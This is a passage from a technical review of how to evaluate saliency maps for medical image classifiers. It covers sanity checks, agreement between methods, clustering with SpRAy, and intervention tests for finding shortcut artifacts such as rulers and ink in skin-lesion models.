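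Some networks also have connections that skip a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a skipped layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. A large change would have been wrong, since the network still behaved much as before.

They also compared methods by blurring the most highlighted regions and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly under randomization, clearly outperformed the input gradient and integrated gradients. They advise using randomization only to establish whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

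Tests that remove parts of the image have a similar weakness, because the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the removed parts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier by deleting the most highlighted patches first (lower scores are better). When the researchers filled the gaps with black, Grad-CAM seemed barely better than deleting patches in random order, scoring 0.347 against 0.355. When they instead made the network ignore the deleted patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

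### Do retrained networks give the same map?

Arun and colleagues consider it desirable for a saliency method to produce similar maps for two copies of a network that start from different random weights, train on the same images and become equally accurate. They set a minimum SSIM of 0.5. On pneumothorax, this repeatability ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two separately trained segmentation networks reached 0.976. No saliency method reached 0.5 when maps from InceptionV3 were compared with maps from DenseNet-121.

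The maps were more consistent for pneumonia. XRAI had a repeatability of 0.836, higher than the dedicated detection network's 0.802, and Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5 for both repeatability and reproducibility. But Grad-CAM located pneumonia less accurately than the average mask, and XRAI failed the randomization check, so no method met all four criteria, even against only the easier baselines.

XRAI's high repeatability is less impressive given its other scores. On pneumothorax, maps of the same X-ray from two trained copies of the network had an SSIM of 0.643, compared with 0.631 for maps of different X-rays from one copy. The original network's map was more similar to an untrained network's map, with an SSIM of 0.814, than to a second trained network's map. XRAI's large, smooth regions may make its maps look alike, which would improve its repeatability score but worsen its result on the randomization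 test.

Disagreement between the maps of separately trained copies is also hard to interpret. Equally accurate skin classifiers can learn different shortcuts, so if one copy relies on rulers and another does not, faithful maps should differ. An auditor can use repeatability to judge whether one trained copy's map can substitute for another's, but not whether either map is right.

The team's earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), also used the label test. The researchers randomly flipped the pneumonia labels, retrained the network and measured how much the maps' overlap with the diseased area changed. The overlap changed most for Grad-CAM and little for the input gradient, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI. This measure favours Grad-CAM, because a map that barely overlaps the diseased area before retraining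 has little overlap to lose.

### Saliency maps against radiologists

A dedicated network is a demanding comparison, and radiologists' outlines also differ, so Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured human performance in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test images of CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the first two served as the human benchmark.

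The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. Eigen-CAM builds its map from the main pattern in the last feature maps, and DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and model, but its average Jaccard index was 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% below. The researchers scored only images in which the finding was present and the model detected it, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap.

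The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the Jaccard index was 76% below the benchmark and the hit rate 66% below. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings. The Jaccard index was about 0.43 lower for the most elongated examples than for the least elongated. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than the radiologists did for consolidation and atelectasis, which are often large and diffuse.

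One of the ten findings, "support devices", is more like a ruler in a skin photo than a disease. It covers pacemakers, catheters and tubes, which are man-made, sharp-edged and often thin. The classifier detected these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device in only 36% of the images. The radiologists' points fell on one in more than 90%.

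This result suggests that Grad-CAM may not find every ruler, even though rulers are conspicuous. However, the 64% figure is not a direct measure of how often it misses. The radiologists were told not to outline heart-monitor wires or stickers on the skin. Patients with tubes probably often have those too, so the classifier may have used them, and a map that correctly highlighted a wire would count as wrong. The brightest point can also fall just beside a thin tube when the grid is coarse.

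Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the saliency method, the classifier or both caused the poor localization.

### Recent re-evaluations

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) shows that passing a sanity check can mean little in practice. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks at one American site and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomization check easily. Randomizing only the last layer reduced the rank correlation with the original maps to 0.03 for DenseNet-121.

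Grad-CAM's pass is unsurprising for DenseNet-121, because the map depends on the last layer by construction. The network averages each of its last feature maps and sums the averages using the last layer's weights. Grad-CAM sums the same feature maps using the same weights, so changing the weights changes how the maps are combined.

The saliency maps hit the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They also failed to identify wrong diagnoses. The researchers expected enrichment of the chest area to be lower when the network wrongly reported a finding. At the training hospital, however, enrichment separated correct from wrong positive findings with an AUC of 0.484, which is no better than guessing. The network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646.

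In Hanoi, enrichment was more informative, at 0.618, but still less informative than confidence. Adding it to a confidence-based error detector made the detector worse there, because enrichment had the opposite relation to errors at the training hospital. If skin images behave similarly, a clinic cannot assume that a diagnosis is more trustworthy when a high share of attribution falls on the lesion.

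*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tests whether maps overlap with the disease more than with control boxes elsewhere, whether they match radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, but every medical model that combined images and text failed at least one. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that using a larger model does not reliably fix poor localization.

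Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays instead of the network. The changes were so subtle that experts picked out the altered images less than 45% of the time. The AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps did not change. This is closer to an artifact audit than randomization is, because it tests whether the map changes when the prediction does.

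### What carries over to rulers and ink

All this evidence comes from other kinds of image, except for the checks that Young and colleagues ran on melanoma classifiers. The localization scores are the hardest to apply to skin images. A pneumothorax is faint and irregular, while a ruler has sharp black lines, so methods that trace edges may find rulers more easily than disease, with fewer misses but more false alarms.

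The randomization check carries over better, but a score for the whole map can hide what happens at the artifact. Suppose a ruler covers 4% of the image, and randomization leaves the map unchanged on the ruler (SSIM of 1) but changes it completely everywhere else (SSIM of 0). The average SSIM is about 0.04, which would easily pass by any of the standards above, even though the highlight on the ruler doesn't depend on training. An auditor can avoid this by calculating SSIM only inside the artifact mask.

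The sanity check compares saliency maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one. The auditor needs to distinguish a trained classifier that relies on a ruler in the image from one that does not, and success on one comparison does not predict success on the other. In the hospital-tag experiments, for example, guided backpropagation separated networks that used the tag from clean ones better than the input gradient did, even though guided backpropagation had failed the check in 2018 and the input gradient had passed.

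## How much do saliency methods disagree about the same prediction?

Saliency methods often disagree, but how much depends on which methods researchers compare and how they measure agreement. On everyday photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, while the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were nearly unrelated. On skin images, the same method has highlighted an artifact for some networks but not others. Nobody appears to have measured how often two methods disagree about a ruler or an ink mark.

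Two saliency maps of the same image can differ because the auditor changed the network, the saliency method or a setting such as the baseline. Different networks may use different evidence, so both maps could be right. If the network is the same, so is its reliance on an artifact such as a ruler, and any difference between the maps comes from the method or its settings.

### Measures of agreement

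In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Most compared the explanations' top features (21 people), the signs of those features (19) and their order (18). Nearly all (24) said the raw values are not comparable, because each method has its own scale.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is top-k overlap, the share of one map's k highest-ranked features that are also among the other map's top k. If the maps are unrelated and the image has n features, the expected overlap is k/n. Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same sign, the same rank, or both. Rank correlation compares the whole order:

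ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two maps. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The sixth measure is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order. Studies of images often instead use SSIM, which compares local patterns.

Two maps can do well on all of these and still disagree about an artifact. Suppose a program divides a skin image into ten regions: five of lesion (L), one of ink and four of bare skin (S). All the attributions are positive, and the two maps rank the regions as follows.

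| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Ink | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Map B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The maps share four of their top five regions, an overlap of 80%. The squared rank differences add up to 30, which gives a rank correlation of 0.82, and 40 of the 45 pairs (89%) are in the same order. Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other measures is below 75%. By that standard these maps agree, although the ink is in the top five of map A and last in map B.

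The problem is worse with pixels. An ink dot 10 pixels across covers about 79 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image. If the brightest 10% of pixels in two maps differ only at the dot, the two sets of pixels still overlap by 98%. With SSIM windows 11 pixels wide, fewer than 1% of the windows touch the dot, so the average SSIM can stay above 0.99 even if the maps differ completely there.

These measures can also exaggerate disagreement. If one map highlights a ruler's ticks and another highlights the skin on either side of them, the maps may share no bright pixels, but an auditor would see a ruler in both.

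It is therefore better to compare the maps at the artifact. For each image, the auditor can use the same rule to decide whether each map highlights the ruler, then count the images where the answers differ. This count also needs to be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. Two unrelated methods that each highlight the ruler in 60% of images would differ on 48% of them.

### Different methods on the same network

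Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a ResNet-18 classifier on 1,449 everyday photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions defined by the outlines of objects in each photograph, agreed closely, with a top-region overlap of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

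Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail explains much of this contrast. Two methods that rank a few large objects have few ways to differ, and LIME and Kernel SHAP also work similarly. Too little computation probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because the researchers used 400 steps for integrated gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, more than is usually recommended.

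Studies of medical images also find disagreement, but few measure it directly. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compares the most salient pixels of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays and reports consistently low overlap. In the breast MRI examples in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but the maps varied more for a scan without a lesion. Methods may agree more when an image has one obvious target, so agreement about a lesion is little reason to expect agreement about a ruler beside it.

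*A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM maps for one network on 300 HAM10000 images. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and weights that feature map by the resulting class score. The average Jaccard index between the most salient fifth of each map and the lesion was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.34 for Score-CAM and 0.35 for Grad-CAM++.

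These averages show that Grad-CAM often highlighted different areas from the other two, but they do not measure agreement between maps. Two maps with the same score could highlight opposite halves of the lesion. All three methods scored below a fixed disc in the middle of the image (0.47), which depends on neither the image nor the network.

For one actinic keratosis, Score-CAM's strongest highlights were in the corners of the image, entirely outside the lesion. An auditor with only this map might suspect that the classifier was using dark corners as a shortcut.

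### Different networks with the same accuracy

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young and colleagues trained 30 Inception networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. They used 6,017 HAM10000 images and held back 200 of each class for testing. The networks had different training samples and settings but similar AUCs, averaging 85%. They made different mistakes, but at least 25 of the 30 misclassified the same 17 images. Three primary care physicians also found these images hard, getting only four, five and six of them right.

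The researchers then compared Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP maps from three networks with the same AUC of 85%. For each method, the maps differed between networks by about 20% in SSIM on average. Sampling noise could account for part of Kernel SHAP's difference, since repeated runs on one network did not match exactly, but it cannot explain Grad-CAM's.

Their weight-randomization test helps put the 20% in context. They randomized selected layers of one network, starting near the output, and measured the drop in SSIM at each of five steps.

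| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 17% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

Switching to another equally accurate network therefore changed the maps about as much as the first randomization step did. Young and colleagues conclude that both methods depend on the network's weights. That is a modest standard, because even if the drops in SSIM are cumulative, the maps kept an SSIM of about 0.65 after all five randomization steps.

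Two networks with the same AUC classified one lesion differently. The first correctly classified it as a melanoma with 0.999 confidence, and the second classified it as a mole with 0.996 confidence. The second network's saliency maps highlighted the dark corners of the image, and Young and colleagues say that this network had learned a spurious correlation.

They may be right, but they did not remove the corners to check. Dark corners were more common in melanomas in the collection that Pewton and colleagues examined, so it is puzzling that they would lead this network to call a melanoma a mole. The correlation could run the other way in HAM10000. Because the two networks gave opposite diagnoses, their maps would be expected to differ even if both were faithful.

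*Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2023) compared the Grad-CAM maps of 11 network architectures on ordinary photographs of six skin conditions, including acne and psoriasis. All 11 networks correctly diagnosed one photograph of vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches, but the maps for four of them highlighted a watermark on the photograph.

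Jalaboi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. None of the maps from the four networks that diagnosed vitiligo best overall highlighted the watermark, which fits this explanation. Erasing the watermark would show whether the networks whose maps highlighted it were the only ones that relied on it. If so, all 11 maps would be right about the watermark.

### Different settings of the same method

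Some settings, such as the number of samples, affect only a map's precision. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. This removes most of the random variation in methods like Kernel SHAP.

More computation cannot settle which baseline to use for integrated gradients or how to summarize a saliency map, and both choices can change the result. In the earlier tick-detector example, replacing a black baseline with a skin-coloured one moved the positive attribution from the skin to the tick. Pfau and colleagues' results on ink conflicted depending on how the maps were summarized. Studies of skin classifiers rarely report maps for more than one setting, so it is unclear how often the setting determines whether an artifact is visible.

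### Choosing the map that looks right

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was an option and gradient × input 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

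Fourteen participants said they encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction at work. Half of them relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

In an artifact audit, someone choosing between saliency maps by intuition would usually pick the one that doesn't highlight the ruler, which is the wrong choice if the classifier relies on the ruler.

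Expert ratings can have the same problem. In early 2023, two dermatologists in São Paulo compared five kinds of saliency map with 100 dermoscopic images of melanomas. They graded the asymmetry, border and colour of each lesion from 0 to 2, then graded each map on corresponding scales. Equal grades counted as total agreement and a difference of one as partial agreement.

| Method | Total agreement | Total or partial agreement |
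|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 93.6% |
| LIME | 35.6% | 89.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 88.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 86.4% |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 84.6% |

The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look. If the grades were random and the three values equally likely, two grades would match exactly 33% of the time and differ by at most one 78% of the time. These are only rough chance levels because real grades are not uniform. For example, a map that always received a 1 would reach 100% in the last column.

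The ratings compare the map with what a dermatologist sees in the lesion, so they measure plausibility and don't test what the classifier used. LIME, for example, did best on asymmetry. The researchers suspect this was because its patchwork maps are almost always asymmetrical, as melanomas often are.

The study was also unlikely to reveal many artifacts because the researchers removed most of the background before classification and chose only melanomas the network had classified correctly.

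### Wrong maps or different questions?

Disagreement between saliency maps may mean that at least one is wrong, or that the methods measure different things and each map can be right about what it measures. Krishna and colleagues found a pattern that supports the second interpretation. In their data on criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected from the formulas, because the first pair measures the effect of small changes to the input, while the second also takes into account the input's value or its distance from a baseline.

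In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that we shouldn't expect methods with different formulas to agree. They compared maps from an early and a late stage of training for three chest X-ray networks, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. One of their methods was LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map by the gradient at that position. The table gives the Jaccard index between the early and late maps.

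| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's maps changed least with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's changed least with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates it, because ResNet50V2's maps changed most with both methods. They conclude that a claim about how stable a network's explanations are should always name the saliency method. A claim that retraining has removed a ruler from a classifier's maps should name it too.

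Naming the method makes the claim accurate, but an auditor still needs to know whether the classifier's output would change without the ruler. A map that highlights the ruler and a map that does not cannot both be right about that. For example, the blank gradient map of the two redundant ink dots correctly shows that small changes to the dots' pixels would not affect the output, but it fails to show that the classifier relies on the dots.

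Two saliency methods can agree and both be wrong, because they can share a weakness, such as a tendency to highlight sharp edges. Developers can also train a network so that the methods agree on its predictions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree. Matching maps from such a network would be weak evidence that either map is faithful.

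### When only one map shows the ruler

Disagreement between two saliency maps may reveal almost nothing about whether a classifier relies on an artifact. Suppose method A highlights 80% of the rulers that a classifier relies on and 50% of those it ignores, while method B highlights 40% and 10%. If their errors are independent, A alone highlights the ruler in 48% of the images where the classifier relies on it (0.8 × 0.6) and 45% of those where it does not (0.5 × 0.9). This disagreement is about equally likely whether or not the classifier relies on the ruler, so it should hardly change an auditor's opinion. These rates are invented, and no study of skin images has measured the real ones.

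When two saliency maps disagree, the auditor should first check that both explain the same class score for the same network. If they do, the pair of methods used may suggest why the maps differ.

| Shows the ruler | Does not show it | Possible reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | The ruler counts towards "benign", or its ticks are too thin for the grid | Map the benign score too, or use an earlier layer |
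| Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients with a black baseline | The ticks are as dark as the baseline | Use a skin-coloured baseline |
| Kernel SHAP | Occlusion | The ticks left uncovered keep the score the same | Cover the whole ruler at once |
| One run of Kernel SHAP | Another run | Sampling noise | Use more samples |

If the maps still disagree about the ruler, the auditor should treat the classifier's reliance on it as unresolved and run an intervention test. Averaging the maps or taking a majority vote would not help, because several methods can miss the same ruler for the same reason.

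The auditor should also choose the methods and settings before seeing any maps, and report the results for all of them. Elangovan and Ting warn that developers could otherwise publish only the method that makes their network look good. If five methods each missed 30% of the rulers a classifier relied on, and their misses were independent, at least one map would omit the ruler in 83% of cases, and a developer could present that map as evidence that the classifier didn't use the ruler.

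## What do pooled maps and direct tests reveal that a single map does not?

Pooling the saliency maps of a whole class can reveal artifacts nobody was looking for, and a direct test can then check whether the classifier's output depends on them. Reading maps one at a time is a poor way to find rare artifacts. About 2% of the images in ISIC 2019 contain ink, so an auditor who looks at 30 random maps has roughly an even chance of seeing no ink.

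### Clustering the maps of a class

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset without a person reading every map. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The method has five steps:

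1. Make an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps and put them on a common scale.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and link each map to its closest neighbours. The result is a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between maps i and j.
4. Compute L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D holds each map's total link strength on its diagonal. If the maps form k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues of L are zero. With real maps they are only close to zero, and the first large gap in the sorted eigenvalues suggests the number of groups.
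5. Assign the maps to clusters using the matching eigenvectors, then look at the images in the clusters that stand apart.

The 6,705 moles in HAM10000 would give about 22.5 million pairs of maps, which a computer could manage, and the auditor would only have to look at a few clusters.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their maps separate into clusters. They used it to find a cluster of garbage trucks with the same watermark among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Someone still has to judge each cluster, because a distinct cluster isn't always a shortcut. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of swimming trunks, and only the third showed a likely shortcut, men's bare upper bodies.

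SpRAy can also miss a shortcut, so a low separation score does not show that a class is free of one. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit for each network. When they coloured every test image, five of the networks fell below 30% accuracy, and SpRAy clearly separated the coloured training images in all five. Another network, trained with coloured eights, often classified other coloured digits as eights, but its separation score was close to zero.

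Several artifacts in skin images could fail to form a cluster. If nearly every image of a class has dark corners, there is no second group to separate those images from. Rulers can lie on any side of the lesion, so two maps that highlight a ruler may have little else in common. Shrinking the maps can erase an ink dot, and clustering cannot recover an artifact that LRP did not highlight. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups of images. This limitation is serious because they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

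Clustering maps alone can also group unrelated images. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, point out that a ruler at the bottom of one picture and an unusual part of the lesion at the bottom of another produce similar maps. They therefore compressed each skin image to 10 numbers and its map to 20, and clustered the images using both. One cluster contained images with black frames, which resemble the dark corners described earlier. Another contained mostly pale lesions with rulers, single hairs or blue markings.

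Because this version also compares the images themselves, black frames could form a cluster even if the classifier ignored them. To check whether the classifier used them, Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted black frames into other images, which changed the prediction from benign to malignant in 22% of cases. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) later repeated the test with five frame designs and five ruler designs. Frames strongly affected all three networks in that study, and rulers had a smaller effect.

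### Adding a band-aid inside the network

Anders and colleagues also studied the coloured band-aids beside benign moles in ISIC 2019. Other researchers had already reported these band-aids, and the paper's SpRAy results come from digits and everyday photographs. The skin experiment is therefore evidence about how to confirm a suspected shortcut, not whether SpRAy's clustering would have found it.

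They trained a VGG-16 network and used images of moles with and without a band-aid to find the direction in its activation space that represents the band-aid, as Pahde and colleagues later did for their masks. They then added that direction to the activations of every image and ran the rest of the network to get the diagnosis.

Adding the direction at the tenth layer of the network's convolutional part raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11. The second average probably covers only the other diagnoses, because about half of the images are moles, whose true class is "mole". Adding the direction at the input instead lowered both probabilities, to 0.00 for "mole" and 0.38 for the true class. A band-aid can have any colour and position, so no single pattern of pixels represents it.

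This test intervenes on the activations instead of the image, so it is only as reliable as the direction it uses. Anders and colleagues checked the direction by running LRP backwards from it on three images. At the tenth layer the maps marked the band-aids precisely, but at the fourth layer they also marked parts of the mole.

Part of the change may have another cause. In their evaluations, Anders and colleagues mixed the direction with the original activations in equal parts, which also weakens the signal from the lesion. A network with less evidence may fall back on the most common class, which in ISIC 2019 is the mole. Adding a random direction of the same strength would show how large this effect is. Pasting real patches into images, as Nauta and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but the internal test is more useful for artifacts that are hard to cut out and paste, such as a colour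 cast.

### Comparing maps with regions that people marked

Clustering needs no outlines, but Singh, Lee and colleagues (2020) used them in *Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest* to find the diagnoses for which a classifier's maps highlighted areas outside the diseased skin. Their network classified ordinary photographs into 26 skin conditions and "other". The development data consisted of 19,870 cases, each with one to six photographs. The network's first choice was correct in 66% of cases.

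For 1,309 randomly chosen test cases, three people marked the region of interest in each photograph, and the researchers made maps with integrated gradients. They compared the brightest part of each map with the area that most of the graders had marked, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the marked area and B is the highlighted area, and a perfect match scores 1. They also computed a rank correlation, which needs no cut-off. Each case received the score of its highest-scoring photograph, so a case with six photographs had six chances to match.

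Averaging these scores by diagnosis showed which classes to inspect. The maps highlighted normal anatomy such as hair, nails and lips. Singh and colleagues call such patterns candidates for spurious associations. "Candidates" is the right word because agreement with a person's outline measures only plausibility. Highlighted hair might indicate a shortcut in a case of eczema, but in a case of hair loss the hair is part of the evidence. The network also received 45 items of information about the patient, such as age and fever, and a map of the photograph cannot show whether the diagnosis depended on them.

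### Comparing region rankings across networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier's saliency maps with those of other networks instead of with human outlines. Its method, OSCAR, uses three networks. To test whether a classifier relies on rulers, these would be the classifier itself, a baseline trained on data in which rulers are equally common in every diagnosis, and a network trained to detect rulers.

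The auditor divides every image into the same regions, averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one ranking per network. If the audited classifier relies on rulers, its ranking should resemble the ruler detector's more than the baseline's ranking can explain. A partial correlation measures this:

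r(T,R | B) = (r(T,R) − r(T,B) r(R,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(R,B)²))

T is the audited classifier, R the ruler detector and B the baseline. If r(T,B) is 0.7, r(R,B) is 0.5 and r(T,R) is 0.35, the partial correlation between T and R is 0, because the baseline accounts for all of their resemblance. If r(T,R) is instead 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.40, and the regions that contribute most to it show where the shortcut may lie.

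Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, with the person's sex as the possible shortcut. The correlations rose with the strength of the shortcut in the training data and stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks or divided the images differently. The method could also distinguish a shortcut confined to a few regions from one spread over the image. This is useful for cues that people cannot see, which Bissoto and colleagues suspect are present in skin images.

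Nobody seems to have tried OSCAR on skin images. It would suit dark corners, which are always in the same regions, better than rulers, which may lie on any side of the image. If the rulers are split evenly among the four sides, no region is highlighted in more than half of the images, so the median ranks may hardly change.

Coloured patches cause a different problem because no malignant lesion had one in the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used. An auditor therefore could not select a subset that includes patches and in which they are equally common in both classes. The auditor would first have to paste patches beside malignant lesions, and the edited images would already allow an intervention test.

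### Measuring reliance without maps

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, does not use maps. It takes concepts that someone has labelled in a set of test images, such as "ruler" or "band-aid", and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together. If two of them explain the same variation, ICON attributes that variation to the stronger one, so a concept that merely tends to occur with melanoma should score close to zero.

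The main test used the classifiers with the planted microscope lens described at the start. As the share of melanoma training images with the lens rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's score at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses.

The researchers measured reliance separately by comparing each classifier's balanced accuracy (its average sensitivity over all diagnoses) on test images with and without the planted lens. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points at 10% exposure to 7.0 at 90%. Only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets, and melanoma is one of nine classes, so a 7-point difference means that sensitivity to melanoma must have fallen by roughly 60 points without the lens.

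Older concept methods produced false positives in the same experiment. The linear probe gave the lens 12% in the clean classifier, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. Rane and colleagues then took test images with the lens and added a timestamp that had not appeared in any training image. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. One method based on concept vectors gave it about 9%, and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on how often it appeared with the lens.

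Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct score for an artifact absent from training. That standard is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still change the output, as pasted patches did in a network trained without them. A low ICON score therefore does not rule out reliance in the sense used here. ICON also assumes that the network represents each concept linearly, and it cannot find a concept missing from its list, though it does measure how much variation the list leaves unexplained. Rane and colleagues recommend following up any concept it flags with a targeted test.

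ICON needs no masks, and in simulations its error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, but the labels have to be complete. The set used for ISIC 2019 labels 260 images as containing rulers, whereas Wegley and colleagues counted 3,445. If most images with rulers are unlabelled, the calculation treats them as ruler-free.

### An audit sequence and its costs

These tools fit together in four steps, starting with the ones that need no suspected artifact.

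| Step | Labels needed | Images and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the maps of each class and inspect the clusters | Diagnoses only | Existing images, one map each; a person to view the clusters |
| Score the maps on each suspected artifact | An artifact mask for each test image | Existing images |
| Compare with a clean model | Whether each training image contains the artifact | A second training run, often on fewer images |
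| Add, remove or crop the artifact | A few cut-outs to add it; masks to remove it; a lesion outline to crop | A few hundred test images; removal also needs a network that fills in skin |

Making the masks is the most work in the second step, but software can draw some of them. Rieger and colleagues masked coloured patches by dividing each image into segments of similar colour and keeping the segments that differed strongly from light skin. That rule would need adjusting for darker skin.

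The amount of data lost in training a clean model depends on the artifact. Removing every image with ink from ISIC 2019 would discard 2% of the data, while removing those with dark corners would discard 36%. Even with a clean model for comparison, the auditor needs the last step, because the attribution on an artifact does not reliably show how much the classifier relies on it.

Adding the artifact usually takes the least work. A few cut-outs are enough if they cover several designs and the auditor keeps them off the lesion. Removing the artifact tests its effect where it originally occurred. Cropping is simple, but it changes more than the artifact, as the paired ink photographs showed.

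Testing more images gives a more precise estimate. If an artifact changes 22% of diagnoses, as the black frames did, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 images and 4 with 400. For each image, the auditor should record the change in the class score as well as any change in diagnosis.
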